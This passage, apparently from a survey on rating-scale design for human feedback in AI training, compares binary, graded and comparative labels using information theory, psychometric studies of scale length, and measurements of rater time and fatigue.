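Noise can also come from inattention, which is harder to detect. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the outputs are close in value from those that are hard because the important difference is hidden. In the second case, one answer may contain a serious error that most raters miss. Both kinds produce votes near 50–50, so the Bradley–Terry model treats both as small differences in quality.

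Xing's model multiplies the difference in quality by the attention raters pay to it. When attention is low, the information in each label falls with the square of attention, so half the attention means a quarter of the information, and four times as many labels are needed to make up for it. Extra levels don't help much with differences that raters overlook, because a rater who missed an error can only grade the wrong impression more precisely.

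### Recovering degree from many yes-or-no labels

So far each output has had one or two labels. If many people judge the same output, the share of yes answers can show how good it is, just as the share who pick A can show how much better A is. Suppose the noise is normal and an output is one noise standard deviation above the cut point. About 84% of raters will say yes. If it is only half a standard deviation above, about 69% will. A developer who knows how noisy the raters are can run this backwards:

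estimated value = cut point + noise standard deviation × z

Here z is the point on a standard normal distribution below which the observed share of yes answers falls. For 84% it is 1.

The estimate works only because raters disagree. Without noise, every rater with the same cut point would give the same answer, and a thousand labels would show only which side of the cut the output is on, which is at most one bit. Ten noisy labels carry 1.23 bits by the formula from McDonnell and colleagues, so a noisy group can tell the developer more than a perfectly consistent one. But the noise has to be independent. If all the raters misjudge an answer for the same reason, adding more raters makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

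Kipnis and Duchi (2019), in *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements*, show how the precision of this estimate depends on where the cut point is. The efficiency of a binary label, compared with an exact report of what the rater perceived, is

f² / (F × (1 − F))

where F is the share of yes answers and f is how quickly that share changes as the value changes. The top of the fraction is large when a small change in quality moves many votes, and the bottom reflects how much the share fluctuates by chance. With the cut point exactly at the true value, f is 0.399 and F is 0.5, so the efficiency is 0.159/0.25, or 0.64. At one noise standard deviation away it is 0.44, and at two it is 0.13. To match 100 exact reports, a developer would need 157 binary labels in the first case, 228 in the second and 763 in the third.

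Binary labels do worst when raters are nearly unanimous. If 20 people judge two answers, one two noise standard deviations above the cut point and the other three, all 20 say yes to the first 63% of the time and to the second 97% of the time. After a unanimous vote, the formula gives an infinite value, which means only that the answer is well above the cut point. Telling the two answers apart would take far more raters or a question with a higher cut point.

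Changing the question is usually the better solution. Kipnis and Duchi prove that no fixed set of yes-or-no questions is maximally efficient for every value, but that with enough labels, a single adjustment is sufficient. The developer makes a rough estimate from a first batch of labels, then moves the cut point close to that estimate. For example, if nearly all raters say the answers are acceptable, the next batch of raters could judge whether they are excellent.

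For comparisons, the equivalent is to choose pairs closer in quality. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) recommends comparisons with uncertain outcomes, because the information in each is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the rater picks A. This product is 0.25 for an even pair, 0.20 for the pair with a true difference of 1, which A wins 73% of the time, and 0.045 for a pair with a difference of 3, which A wins 95% of the time. Xing's hidden differences are an exception, since raters can split close to 50–50 when they have all missed the difference that matters.

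Grades help most with pairs in which one response is much better than the other. For a four-grade comparison from "A much better" to "B much better", with cut points at 1, 0 and −1 and the logistic noise of the Bradley–Terry model, the same kind of calculation gives each label's efficiency relative to an exact report of the perceived difference.

| True difference | Binary comparison | Four grades |
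|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 94% |
| 1 | 59% | 86% |
| 3 | 14% | 32% |

The binary figure peaks at 75% with logistic noise, compared with 64% with normal noise, because logistic noise has heavier tails, which make exact reports less valuable. Grades increase the information in each label by about a quarter for the even pair and more than double it for the most lopsided pair. Most of the information about the most lopsided pair is still lost, because even "much better" begins at a difference of 1.

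Developers could also ask different raters different yes-or-no questions, so that the group covers several cut points. McDonnell, Stocks and colleagues calculated the best cut points for a group of noisy binary raters in *Point singularities and suprathreshold stochastic resonance in optimal coding*. When there is little noise, the cut points should be spread across the range of quality. As noise increases, the best cut points cluster at fewer values. In a very large group, every rater should use the same central cut point once the noise's standard deviation exceeds about 0.91 times that of the true values. In the example with equal variances, this ratio is 1, so asking everyone the same question is the best use of many binary labels.

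This all assumes the noise is the same for every output. Xing gives an example in which it isn't. A is better than B and B is better than C, but the differences involving A are harder to notice. Suppose A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, while B wins 88% of its comparisons with C. The majority is right about every pair, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B first, because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A, and collecting more votes doesn't correct the ranking.

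### Badly placed cut points and unused levels

A coarse scale keeps the best-case share of variance only if its cut points are in the right places, and raters don't choose their cut points to maximize that share. Cohen calculated that a binary split keeps 0.64 of the variance when the cut is at the mean, 0.58 when it is half a standard deviation away, 0.44 at one standard deviation and 0.27 at one and a half. With a cut one standard deviation from the mean, a researcher needs about 130% more cases than with the full scale.

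These numbers match the efficiencies for a single output because the formula is the same, but the distance is now relative to the spread of quality across outputs instead of the noise in judging one output.

Off-center cuts are mainly a problem for absolute ratings. In a comparison, the cut between A and B is at zero, which is also the center of the differences if the two outputs appear in random order. The cut for a thumbs-up may be off-center. If users approve of 84% of a chatbot's answers, the cut is one standard deviation below the mean, and the rating keeps at most 44% of the variance. That share falls further as the chatbot improves.

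A graded scale can fail in the same way. Suppose raters give the top grade on a five-point scale to 84% of answers, the second to 9%, and the other three to 4%, 2% and 1%. For a normally distributed value, these labels keep about 47% of the variance, well below the 64% that a single cut in the middle keeps. If only half the answers get the top grade, and 34%, 9%, 4% and 2% get the lower four, the share rises to 79%, slightly below the best three-level scale. It drops to 75% if the developer treats the grades as the numbers 1 to 5 instead of giving each grade the average value of the answers in it.

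Raters don't need to use all the grades equally often. Five grades with 20% of answers each keep 90% of the variance, compared with 92% for the best five-grade scale, which gives the middle grade nearly three times as many answers as either end. It is a much worse sign when answers pile up at one end than when many fall in the middle grade.

### A model in which fewer options can be better

With the best cut points, adding a level never increases the error, because a rater could always leave it unused. Ganzfried and Yusuf (2016), in *Optimal Number of Choices in Rating Contexts*, nevertheless found many cases in which fewer options did better. In their model, raters have true scores from 0 to 99 and compress them into 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 equally wide grades. The model then rescales the grades so that the lowest counts as 0 and the highest as 99. It measures error as the distance between the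 average rescaled grade and the average true score.

In the simplest example, half the scores on a continuous scale from 0 to 100 are 30 and half are 60, so the average is 45. With two options, 30 becomes 0 and 60 becomes 100, so the average is 50, an error of 5. With three options, 30 becomes 0 and 60 becomes 50, so the average is 25, an error of 20.

Ganzfried and Yusuf then simulated 100,000 items, each with a randomly generated distribution of scores. Ten options had the smallest error 53% of the time, and two options did 5.6% of the time. In direct comparisons, two options beat three in 37% of cases and ten in 8.3%. The average error was 0.19 for ten options and 1.32 for two. When scores came from a normal distribution instead, two options beat ten only 4.4% of the time.

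Much of this depends on judging a scale by how accurate its average is. In the example, the individual scores are off by 30 and 40 points with two options, but in opposite directions, so the errors nearly cancel in the average. With three options, the scores are off by 30 and 10 points, both too low. A hotel website that publishes only average ratings might reasonably prefer two options, but a developer who trains a reward model on individual labels would do better with three, because the mean squared error is 500 instead of 1,250.

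The result also depends on the stretching. If each grade stood for the average of the scores inside it, as in Max's scales, the overall average would be exactly right with any number of options. The raters in the model make no mistakes, so the result doesn't come from people finding ten-point scales difficult.

Ganzfried and Yusuf imitated reviewers who avoid extremes. On a ten-grade scale from 0 to 9, they raised any grade below 3 to 3 and lowered any grade above 7 to 7. Two options then gave a more accurate average than ten in 93% of cases. But this restriction removes three grades at the bottom and only two at the top, which by itself raises the average by about 3 points out of 100. When they restricted the grades to 3 through 6, which is symmetrical, two options were more accurate only 32% of the time. The danger is therefore mostly one-sided avoidance, because raters who won't give low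 grades can make a ten-point average less accurate than a two-point one.

Ganzfried and Yusuf also tried a version in which each grade counts as the midpoint of its range. Three options then had the lowest average error, at 0.47 compared with 0.50 for ten. This seems to be an artifact of using whole-number scores. With ten options, the scores from 0 to 9 all count as 5 although their average is 4.5, and the other nine grades are also half a point too high. With three options, the grades don't divide the scores evenly and the offset is smaller.

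In tests on real ratings, having more options mostly reduced the error. Ganzfried and Yusuf compressed 675,069 TripAdvisor ratings of 1,842 hotels from five levels to two, three or four. With the stretched grades, the average error in the overall rating was 1.04 for two levels, 0.31 for three and 0.15 for four. The error also fell steadily with more options for ratings of French presidential candidates, but the number of options made almost no difference for ratings of jokes when each grade counted as its midpoint. None of these tests accounted for any downside of the extra options, and Ganzfried and Yusuf cite research suggesting that coarser ratings can provide more information per second of a rater's time.

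## How many points people can use consistently

The calculations so far assume that a rater applies the same cut points every time. People don't, and every extra point on a scale adds another boundary they can apply inconsistently. Psychologists and survey researchers have looked for the best number of points since the 1920s, mostly by asking people about their own attitudes and experiences. Their recommendations range from two points to 25, largely because they measured different things.

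### The dispute from 1924 to 1985

*Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (Preston and Colman, 2000) traces the case for seven points to Percival Symonds, who in 1924 was interested in reliability between raters. A coarser scale lowers the correlation between two raters' ratings. Symonds accepted a drop from 0.91 to 0.90, a limit he called arbitrary, as quoted in Pemberton's *A Technique For Determining the Optimum Rating Scale of Opinion Measures*. He accepted larger drops when the correlation started lower, such as from 0.63 to 0.60 or from 0.36 to 0.30.

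Based on the best-case losses in the previous section, raters whose exact judgements correlate at 0.63 need seven points to stay within this limit. Raters who correlate at 0.36 need only four, and raters who correlate at 0.91 need more than ten. Seven is therefore the right number only for moderately reliable raters, and only if one accepts the limit Symonds picked.

Pemberton had 450 students at the University of Southern California mark how far they favored or opposed twenty proposals for new laws, using a scale of 5, 7, 9 or 11 points. Two days later they did it again on the same scale. Across five of the proposals, the first and second answers correlated at 0.75 with five points, 0.82 with seven, 0.79 with nine and 0.80 with eleven. Different students used each scale, so differences between the groups could explain the slightly lower correlations above seven points. Pemberton also warned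 that other tests might favor other scales.

The usual psychological argument for seven points comes from *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956), a review of experiments on simple sensations. In one experiment, people heard a tone and identified it by number. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but they made frequent mistakes with five or more. However many tones the experimenter used, the answers carried at most about 2.5 bits of information, enough to tell about six tones apart. Across the sensations reviewed, the limits ranged from 1.6 bits (about 3 categories) for the curvature of a line to 3.9 bits (about 15 categories) for the position of a pointer, with an average equivalent to about 6.5 categories.

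Extra points on a scale don't necessarily do harm, even if people can't tell them all apart. In another experiment Miller describes, people judged the position of a pointer that could appear in 5, 10, 20 or 50 places. Some could answer with any number from 0 to 100, and others could name only the places where the pointer might be. The answers carried about the same amount of information either way.

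Miller was also more cautious about rating scales than many people who cite the paper. Miller ended it by listing the seven-point scale alongside the seven seas and the seven deadly sins, and suspected that all these sevens were "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence", even though the results for tones seemed to support the habit of using seven points.

Other researchers asked how much information a whole set of ratings transmits. According to Preston and Colman, Garner (1960) concluded that scales with more than 20 points transmitted the most, while Green and Rao (1970) found little gain beyond six or seven points. Both could be right, because extra points can keep adding information in amounts too small to matter.

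In 1971, however, Matell and Jacoby compared scales with 2 to 19 points and concluded that neither reliability nor validity depended on the number of points. In their view, two or three points were enough, and researchers who had already used a longer scale could merge the answers into two or three groups without losing reliability or validity.

In 1980 E. P. Cox (not the statistician David Cox from the previous section) reviewed the dispute and described it as a trade-off between signal and noise, because finer scales can transmit more information but also produce more error if people can't use them properly. Van Bebber, Wigman and colleagues (2019) summarize his advice in *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale*. Two or three points transmit too little information, and more than nine add little benefit. An odd number is preferable if a neutral answer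 makes sense, which leaves five, seven or nine. Cox didn't think any one number suited every purpose.

In *The Effect of Number of Rating Scale Categories* (1985), Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer used a computer to simulate pairs of raters who gave the same grade a fixed share of the time, and compared scales with 2 to 100 points. When the raters agreed 60% of the time, reliability was 0.54 with seven points and 0.59 with a hundred. The largest gain in reliability came from going from two points to three.

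The assumption of fixed agreement seems to explain the result. Suppose two raters give the same grade with probability a, and otherwise pick two different grades at random. If there are N equally common grades, their ratings correlate at

a − (1 − a) / (N − 1)

For a = 0.6, the formula gives 0.20 with two points, 0.40 with three, 0.53 with seven and 0.60 with a hundred, which matches both published figures to within about 0.01. The last term shrinks quickly regardless of how people rate. Real raters who match 60% of the time on a seven-point scale would match much less often on a hundred-point scale, so the simulation can't show how many points people can use.

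### Eleven scales in one questionnaire

Preston and Colman asked 149 people, 134 of them students at the University of Leicester, to pick a store or restaurant they had visited and rate its overall quality from 0 to 100. Each person then rated five aspects of its service, such as promptness and individual attention, on every scale from 2 to 11 points and on a 101-point scale. The order of the scales was random for each person. One to three weeks later, 129 of them filled in the questionnaire again.

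In the table, test–retest reliability is the correlation between the first and second occasions. Internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) measures how strongly the five answers correlate with one another. Criterion validity is the correlation between the total of the five answers and the overall rating from 0 to 100. The last three columns show how respondents rated each scale, also from 0 to 100.

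| Points | Test–retest reliability | Internal consistency | Criterion validity | Easy to use | Quick to use | Allows self-expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 78.6 | 86.6 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 81.4 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 82.0 | 85.5 | 52.0 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 83.7 | 85.1 | 63.7 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 81.3 | 84.5 | 63.4 |
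| 7 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 82.3 | 83.5 | 69.0 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 81.5 | 83.1 | 68.8 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 81.0 | 82.1 | 72.9 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 83.2 | 82.9 | 76.0 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 73.1 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 74.1 | 70.6 | 79.3 |

When people repeated their ratings, two-point scales were significantly less reliable than scales with six to ten points, three-point scales were significantly less reliable than those with six to eleven, and four-point scales were significantly less reliable than those with eight or nine. The scales did not differ significantly in internal consistency or criterion validity.

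The 101-point scale was also significantly less reliable than the eight- and nine-point scales. This is the experiment's main evidence that a scale can be too fine, but it is fairly weak. Eleven scales make 55 pairs, and about three would pass the usual significance test by chance if all the scales were equally reliable. Respondents also wrote down a number for the 101-point scale but circled a printed number for the others, which could explain the difference.

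To measure how well each scale distinguished good service from bad, Preston and Colman also checked how clearly its totals separated the third of respondents with the highest overall ratings from the third with the lowest. The three-point scale did significantly worse than the nine- and 101-point scales, and no other differences were significant. They then correlated the answers on each scale with a combined score from all eleven. The correlations were significantly weaker for the two-, three- and four-point scales than for all the longer ones, but eight of the eleven scales in the combined score had five or more points, which gave the longer scales an advantage.

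From these results, Preston and Colman recommend seven, nine or ten points and consider the popularity of five-point scales less justified. But the five-point scale wasn't significantly worse than any longer scale in any of these tests. The experiment gives good reason to use at least five points but little reason to prefer seven to five.

Respondents' opinions of the scales varied far more than the scales' performance. Their ratings of how well a scale let them express themselves rose from 17.8 for two points to 79.3 for 101, while they perceived the short scales as the quickest to use. Ratings for ease of use varied less. They were highest for five, ten and seven points, and dropped from 83.2 for ten points to 76.7 for eleven. This drop is more likely because people are used to marks out of ten and almost never see a scale from 1 to 11 than because one more point overloaded them.

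Preston and Colman point out that people who can't express what they think may become frustrated and answer less carefully, which is a reason to take these preferences seriously. But respondents can feel that a scale captures their views without giving better answers on it. Respondents in the study thought the 101-point scale captured their feelings best, but their answers on it were no more valid than on most of the other scales.

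### Evidence since 2000

Designers of health questionnaires often fit a version of the threshold model to patients' answers to estimate whether each option is the most likely answer at some level of health. If an option never is, they may merge it with its neighbor. *Literature review to assemble the evidence for response scales* (Gries, Berry and colleagues, 2018) describes such an analysis for PROMIS, a large bank of questions on pain, fatigue and other symptoms. Four to six options usually worked best, and with more than six the analysts typically had to merge at least two.

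The experiments in the same review mostly favor five options over two or three. Among 3,919 people with chronic conditions, going from three options to five cut the share with the best possible score from 20.2% to 16.0%, so the finer scale picked up some mild problems that the coarser one had missed. But a study of 579 hospital patients in Singapore found three options about as good as five. Among 412 students, a scale with seven options was slightly more reliable than one with five and predicted behavior about equally well.

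A scale can lose precision in part of its range even when its overall correlations barely change. Van Bebber and colleagues studied a Dutch questionnaire that asks how often people have had symptoms of distress, with five options from "no" to "very often or constantly". Practitioners usually merge the top three options before adding up the answers. Merging them lowered the correlations with other measures by less than 0.02, but it made the scores clearly less precise for people with medium or high distress. A developer who merges "good" with "excellent" could similarly lose precision if most of a chatbot's answers are at least good.

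*Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales* (Kutscher and Eid, 2024) compared longer scales in a much larger sample. It analyzed the answers of 6,836 US online workers to eight statements about well-being, such as "I lead a purposeful and meaningful life". Each worker first rated the statements on a randomly assigned scale of 4, 6 or 11 points. After some other questionnaires, the workers chose one of the three scales and rated the same statements again.

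People use longer scales in a less orderly way. Kutscher and Eid used a model to sort the workers into groups by how they used their assigned scale. They counted a boundary between grades as out of order when workers skipped a grade. In the least orderly group for each scale, 17% of the boundaries were out of order with four points, 48% with six and 63% with 11. Even the most orderly users of the 11-point scale distinguished only about seven levels.

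An 11-point scale that works like a seven-point scale isn't necessarily worse than an actual seven-point scale. A grade may never be the most likely answer because it covers a narrow range, even if people apply it consistently. After Kutscher and Eid corrected for the different habits, reliability still rose with the number of points, from 0.67 with four to 0.69 with six and 0.72 with eleven. The correlation between well-being and self-esteem fell from 0.50 to 0.45 to 0.41, while the correlation with conscientiousness hardly changed. Nobody knows the true correlation between well-being and self-esteem, so it's hard to tell which scale came closest to it.

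When workers could choose their scale, 46% chose the six-point scale, 30% the 11-point scale and 24% the four-point scale. The share who used their scale in the ordinary way rose from 40–46% to 55–58%, and the reliability of the 11-point scale rose to 0.82. Some of this improvement may come from practice, since workers always used the chosen scale second. Letting raters choose would also be awkward for a developer, who would have to convert grades from different scales before comparing them.

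*Methodology in core outcome set (COS) development* (2021) reports an experiment that is closer to AI feedback, because participants rated a list of items and not themselves. Remus, Smith and Wuytack asked 205 patients, clinicians, researchers and others which outcomes should be measured in studies of pelvic girdle pain, and randomly assigned each person a five-point or nine-point scale. After three rounds, twice as many outcomes had reached consensus on the five-point scale as on the nine-point scale.

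Finding more "important" outcomes on five points than on nine doesn't mean that people agree more on five. Remus and colleagues counted a rating as "important" if it was in the top two grades of five or the top three of nine, which is 40% of one scale and 33% of the other. An earlier study they cite found the reverse, with nearly twice as many important outcomes on nine points as on three. A rule such as "keep everything rated 4 or higher" has no exact equivalent on another scale, so a developer who changes the number of points has to choose a new cutoff.

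### Why the studies disagree

Simulations can show the benefit of extra points leveling off, but they rarely show ratings getting worse, because simulated raters don't get tired or confused. In *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity* (2008), Lozano and colleagues simulated answers to 30-question scales with two to nine options. Reliability and validity kept improving as they added options, but hardly at all after seven. Studies of real people, such as Pemberton's, sometimes find a decline. In 1954, Bendig found that raters agreed less on 11-point scales than on shorter ones.

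Another reason is that many studies add up the answers to several questions, which hides most of the difference between scales. If a single answer has reliability r, the total of k similar answers has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For totals of five answers, Preston and Colman found an internal consistency of 0.79 with three points and 0.85 with seven. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a single answer would have a reliability of about 0.43 with three points and 0.53 with seven. Totals of 30 such answers would reach 0.96 and 0.97, and a researcher could reasonably conclude that the number of points made no difference. This may be part of why Matell and Jacoby found no effect. For a developer who collects one label per output, the relevant difference is between 0.43 and 0.53.

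Researchers also mean different things by reliability. One meaning is internal consistency, which goes up if some people pick extreme grades whatever the question is about. Lee Cronbach, after whom the usual measure of internal consistency is named, warned that scales with more points could become more reliable in this way but less valid.

Very short scales can produce more stable answers over time. *How Many Scale Points Should I Include for Attitudinal Questions?* (Maitland, 2009) reviews Duane Alwin's analysis of more than 300 survey questions that people answered on several occasions. Two-point scales were the most reliable, followed by scales with four, five and nine points. Six- and seven-point scales were less reliable. One explanation is that two points record only the direction of an attitude, while longer scales also record its strength, which may be less stable.

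The hardest problem is that attitude studies seldom have an outside measure to check answers against. Preston and Colman checked them against the respondent's own rating of the same restaurant or store a few pages earlier in the questionnaire. Simms and colleagues, in *Does the Number of Response Options Matter?* (2019), randomly assigned 1,358 students to answer a personality questionnaire on scales with 2 to 11 options or by marking a line. Scales with two to five options gave less precise scores, but their correlations with other measures didn't show the same pattern. Hancock and Klockars (1991) did have objective measurements of the things people rated. Nine-point ratings matched those measurements better than five-point ratings did, according to Preston and Colman. This is some of the best evidence for using more than five points.

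### What carries over to judging AI outputs

Most of these studies measure differences between people, whereas a developer wants to measure differences between outputs. *Maximum Versus Meaningful Discrimination in Scale Responses* (Viswanathan and Sudman, 1992) follows Cox in treating scales for these two purposes as separate kinds. Someone who gives high grades to everything will probably do so again next week, which counts as reliability in an attitude study but as error in AI feedback.

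Suppose 40% of the variation in a set of ratings comes from the quality of the outputs, 40% from differences in how strict the raters are, and 20% from chance. If the same raters graded the same outputs again, the two sets of ratings would correlate at 0.8, although only 40% of the variation reflects quality. Much of the consistency in Preston and Colman's figures of 0.86 to 0.94 may likewise come from how strict each rater is, so a developer shouldn't expect figures close to these from people grading a chatbot's answers.

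Raters are also likely to be less consistent about AI text than about themselves. People usually know whether they liked a restaurant, but someone who reads an unfamiliar answer about tax law has to form an opinion on the spot. If perceived differences are normally distributed, the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers corresponds to a correlation of about 0.40 between the two groups' perceptions, and by Symonds's rule four levels would be enough. The rule was arbitrary, but it suggests that findings favoring nine or ten points, which came from people with stable opinions, are a poor guide to AI feedback.

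Miller's limit doesn't apply directly either, because it concerns stimuli that differ in a single respect. AI answers differ in accuracy, tone, length and much else, and people can tell apart far more things when they differ in several ways. In one experiment that Miller describes, listeners rated six properties of each sound separately, and together the ratings could identify about 150 sounds. An overall grade loses this detail. An accurate but rude answer and a polite but vague one may both get 3 out of 5, and a ten-point scale wouldn't show how they differ.

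Even distinctions that raters make consistently may not matter to anyone. Viswanathan and Sudman give the example of shoppers who think of breakfast cereals as either high or low in calories. The shoppers might use a five-point scale reliably, but a difference between 4 and 5 wouldn't affect what they bought. To test the idea, Viswanathan and Sudman first had people sort products into as many groups as seemed natural. When people rated the products, they used fewer points for qualities with fewer natural groups. Raters of a chatbot's answers could likewise reliably grade small differences in polish that its users would never care about.

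The finding that very coarse scales lose information is the most likely to apply to feedback on AI, because grouping different judgments under one label discards the differences between them, and experiments show the loss too. For absolute ratings, five points is a sensible default when the developer needs to know how good an output is, and seven is reasonable if the raters know the subject well. Nine or ten points probably do little harm, but raters may not use them all. A 100-point scale is harder to justify, because people find it slower and harder to use, and the experiments don't show that it produces better answers.

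The evidence for comparative labels is much thinner, because all of these experiments on the number of points used absolute ratings. Miller lists relative judgements as one of the ways people get around their limits, so raters may be able to make finer distinctions when they see two answers side by side. Comparison scales also split their levels between two directions, so a six-level scale has only three strengths of preference and an eight-level scale has four, which is fewer than most people can manage when they rate a single thing. Raters can probably handle three or four strengths, but we can't confirm this from the attitude studies.

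## Counting the time and effort each label costs

Even if raters can use a finer scale consistently, they may need more time for each label, and a developer with a fixed budget then gets fewer labels. A rater has to read the output, or both outputs in a comparison, and then choose a grade. The number of levels mainly affects the time spent choosing, so a finer scale adds proportionally less time per label when the outputs take longer to read.

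### Reading and grading

In *Rating*, Sparling and Sen (2011) timed 348 people as they gave 12,847 ratings of movies and product reviews in an online survey. Each person used four scales: a "like" button with no negative option, thumbs up or down, five stars, and a 100-point slider. People rated movies from memory but had to read the reviews on the page. To measure mental effort, Sparling and Sen also timed how quickly people clicked a button that turned red at a random moment, since someone who is thinking hard should take longer to react.

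| Scale | Seconds per movie | Seconds per review | Share of items rated | Seconds to react to the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like only | 3.12 | 13.59 | 39.4% | 5.47 |
| Thumbs | 3.91 | 15.47 | 73.9% | 5.89 |
| Five stars | 4.09 | 16.39 | 69.5% | 5.98 |
| Slider | 5.13 | 17.06 | 67.9% | 6.13 |

Finer scales took longer, but the overall difference between thumbs and five stars was not statistically significant. The slider took 1.2 seconds (31%) longer than thumbs for a movie and 1.6 seconds (10%) longer for a review. The percentage is smaller for reviews because most of the time goes into reading them. Sparling and Sen suggest that people first recall or read an item and then rate it, and that the scale has less effect on the first stage.

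These figures somewhat understate the extra time the slider takes, because they are averages over all the items on a page, including skipped ones, and people skipped more items with the slider. If the share of skipped items rose equally for movies and reviews, each slider rating took about 43% longer than a thumbs rating for movies and 20% longer for reviews.

Sliders probably take longer partly because people have to aim the handle. In *Completion Times and Preference for Sliders vs. Numeric Scales*, Lewis and Sauro had 212 people rate shopping websites on questions that normally have five or eleven points. Answering took about 37% longer with sliders than with ordinary buttons, and the ratings were not noticeably different. A developer who wants seven or nine levels can save some of this time by using buttons.

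The reaction times are not good evidence that finer scales make people think harder. Only the "like" button differed significantly from the other scales, and for reviews people reacted slightly faster with the slider than with thumbs. People may spend longer on finer scales at about the same level of effort.

The grade people choose also affects how long they take. On the five-star scale, a three-star review took about 2.5 seconds longer than a one-star review, more than the average difference between thumbs and the slider. Reading and grading aren't fully separate, because people seemed to read faster once they could tell that a review was very good or very bad. Sparling and Sen point out that participants may have stopped caring about the rest of the review, since few were shopping for a blender.

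### Measured times for AI outputs

AI outputs usually take much longer to read than product reviews. At 250 words a minute, a 500-word answer takes two minutes to read, so an extra 1.6 seconds to choose a grade adds about 1%. An extra second would matter more for the clips that Christiano and colleagues used, because contractors needed only three to five seconds for each comparison.

Even much more detailed feedback can add little time when the material is slow to read. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) gave annotators a difficult question, a source document and two long answers. Choosing between the answers took 419 seconds on average. When annotators also highlighted the passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons for each, the average rose to 455 seconds, or 9% more. This is similar to the 6–10% extra time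 that Whitfill and Slocum's labelers reported for naming a price.

The 9% figure is surprisingly low, because annotators marked about ten passages per pair and ticked about 40 boxes, which would be hard to do in 36 seconds. CH-Wang and colleagues think that people who make a plain choice already have to work out their reasons, so writing them down adds little. If so, asking how much better the chosen answer is should also take little extra time, because the rater has already thought about the differences.

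Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, compared scales more directly and reported that a binary comparison took 45.2 seconds and a five-point one took 52.8 seconds. These figures deserve little weight because each scale had only five annotators, and adjusting several sliders reportedly took just 38.1 seconds in the same experiment, which is hard to believe.

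Changing what raters have to check can affect labeling time much more than changing the number of levels. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers evaluated legal work written by an AI model. Comparing two documents took a median of 1.92 minutes, while scoring one document against a detailed list of criteria took 4.73 minutes. For each task, a lawyer saw three documents and either compared all three pairs or scored all three, so the difference doesn't come from having more documents to read.

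Faster judgements can also be more superficial. The better documents in this experiment tended to be longer, so Yang and colleagues collected 300 more comparisons in which they reversed which document was longer. They estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better documents. Longer legal work may be better, but some lawyers may have chosen the longer document to save time.

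Developers can use the recorded times to catch the most careless ratings. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had evaluators grade each pair of answers on five qualities and discarded ratings made in under 10 seconds. Almost nobody can read two medical answers and give five grades that quickly, so this limit removes only obvious carelessness. A limit that increases with the length of the answers would catch more.

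For larger pieces of work, choosing a grade takes negligible time compared with examining the work, so limiting evaluators to a binary choice saves almost no time. Evaluators for the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which tests AI systems on freelance projects, took 11.4 minutes on average to judge whether an AI had done a project well enough. They took 17.4 minutes to compare two AI versions of a project, with a tie as a third option. Most of the extra six minutes presumably went into examining the second version. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts took over an hour on average for each comparison of professional work such as slide decks and spreadsheets.

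### Fatigue

Raters get faster with practice. Sparling and Sen's respondents took 12.5 seconds per item on the first page of ratings and 8.4 seconds on the fourth. But people who rate for weeks may also get tired or careless, and the effect of this on their speed can be hard to separate from the effect of practice.

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, mostly as positive, negative or neutral. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. As the work went on, two of the students also more often gave the same label several times in a row, which suggests they were paying less attention.

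Working faster doesn't seem to explain the decline. The students sped up most early on, while agreement was still high, and agreement fell most after their speed had leveled off. Abdulmumin and colleagues found that the time between the students' labels predicted agreement better. Agreement was 0.98 when all three students labeled a tweet within a minute of each other and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The later batches overlapped with university deadlines, so the students spread the work over more days.

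Agreement of 0.98 is suspiciously high for a subjective task. The students were supposed to work independently, but those who labeled the same tweets within the same minute may have been sitting together and talking. If so, agreement fell partly because they stopped conferring, and the lower figures are closer to their real agreement.

Most disagreements were between negative and neutral, and these became more common in later batches. This suggests that tired raters first lose the distinctions between neighboring grades, which would make labels on a fine scale deteriorate faster than labels on a coarse one. But all the students used the same labels, so the study can't test this. A developer can check for this decline by repeating a few items in each batch and comparing how consistently they are labeled early and late in the project.

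### Information per second

A slower label can still be worth collecting if it carries enough extra information. Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *How Many Bits Per Rating*, propose dividing the information in a rating by the time it takes to give. They want to measure the mutual information between a person's rating and the preference behind it, but nobody can observe the preference directly.

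They get around this by asking the same person to rate the same item twice. Suppose the preference stays the same, and the noise in one rating is unrelated to the noise in the other. Then the first rating can help predict the second only by revealing something about the preference. Each rating is a noisy report of the preference, and noise can lose information but never add it. So the two ratings can't share more information with each other than one of them shares with the preference:

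I(first rating; second rating) ≤ I(rating; preference)

The left side needs only the two ratings, and it gives a lower bound on the right side.

For example, suppose people give thumbs up half the time and repeat their earlier answer 80% of the time. Before seeing the first rating, the uncertainty about the second is one bit. After seeing it, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits

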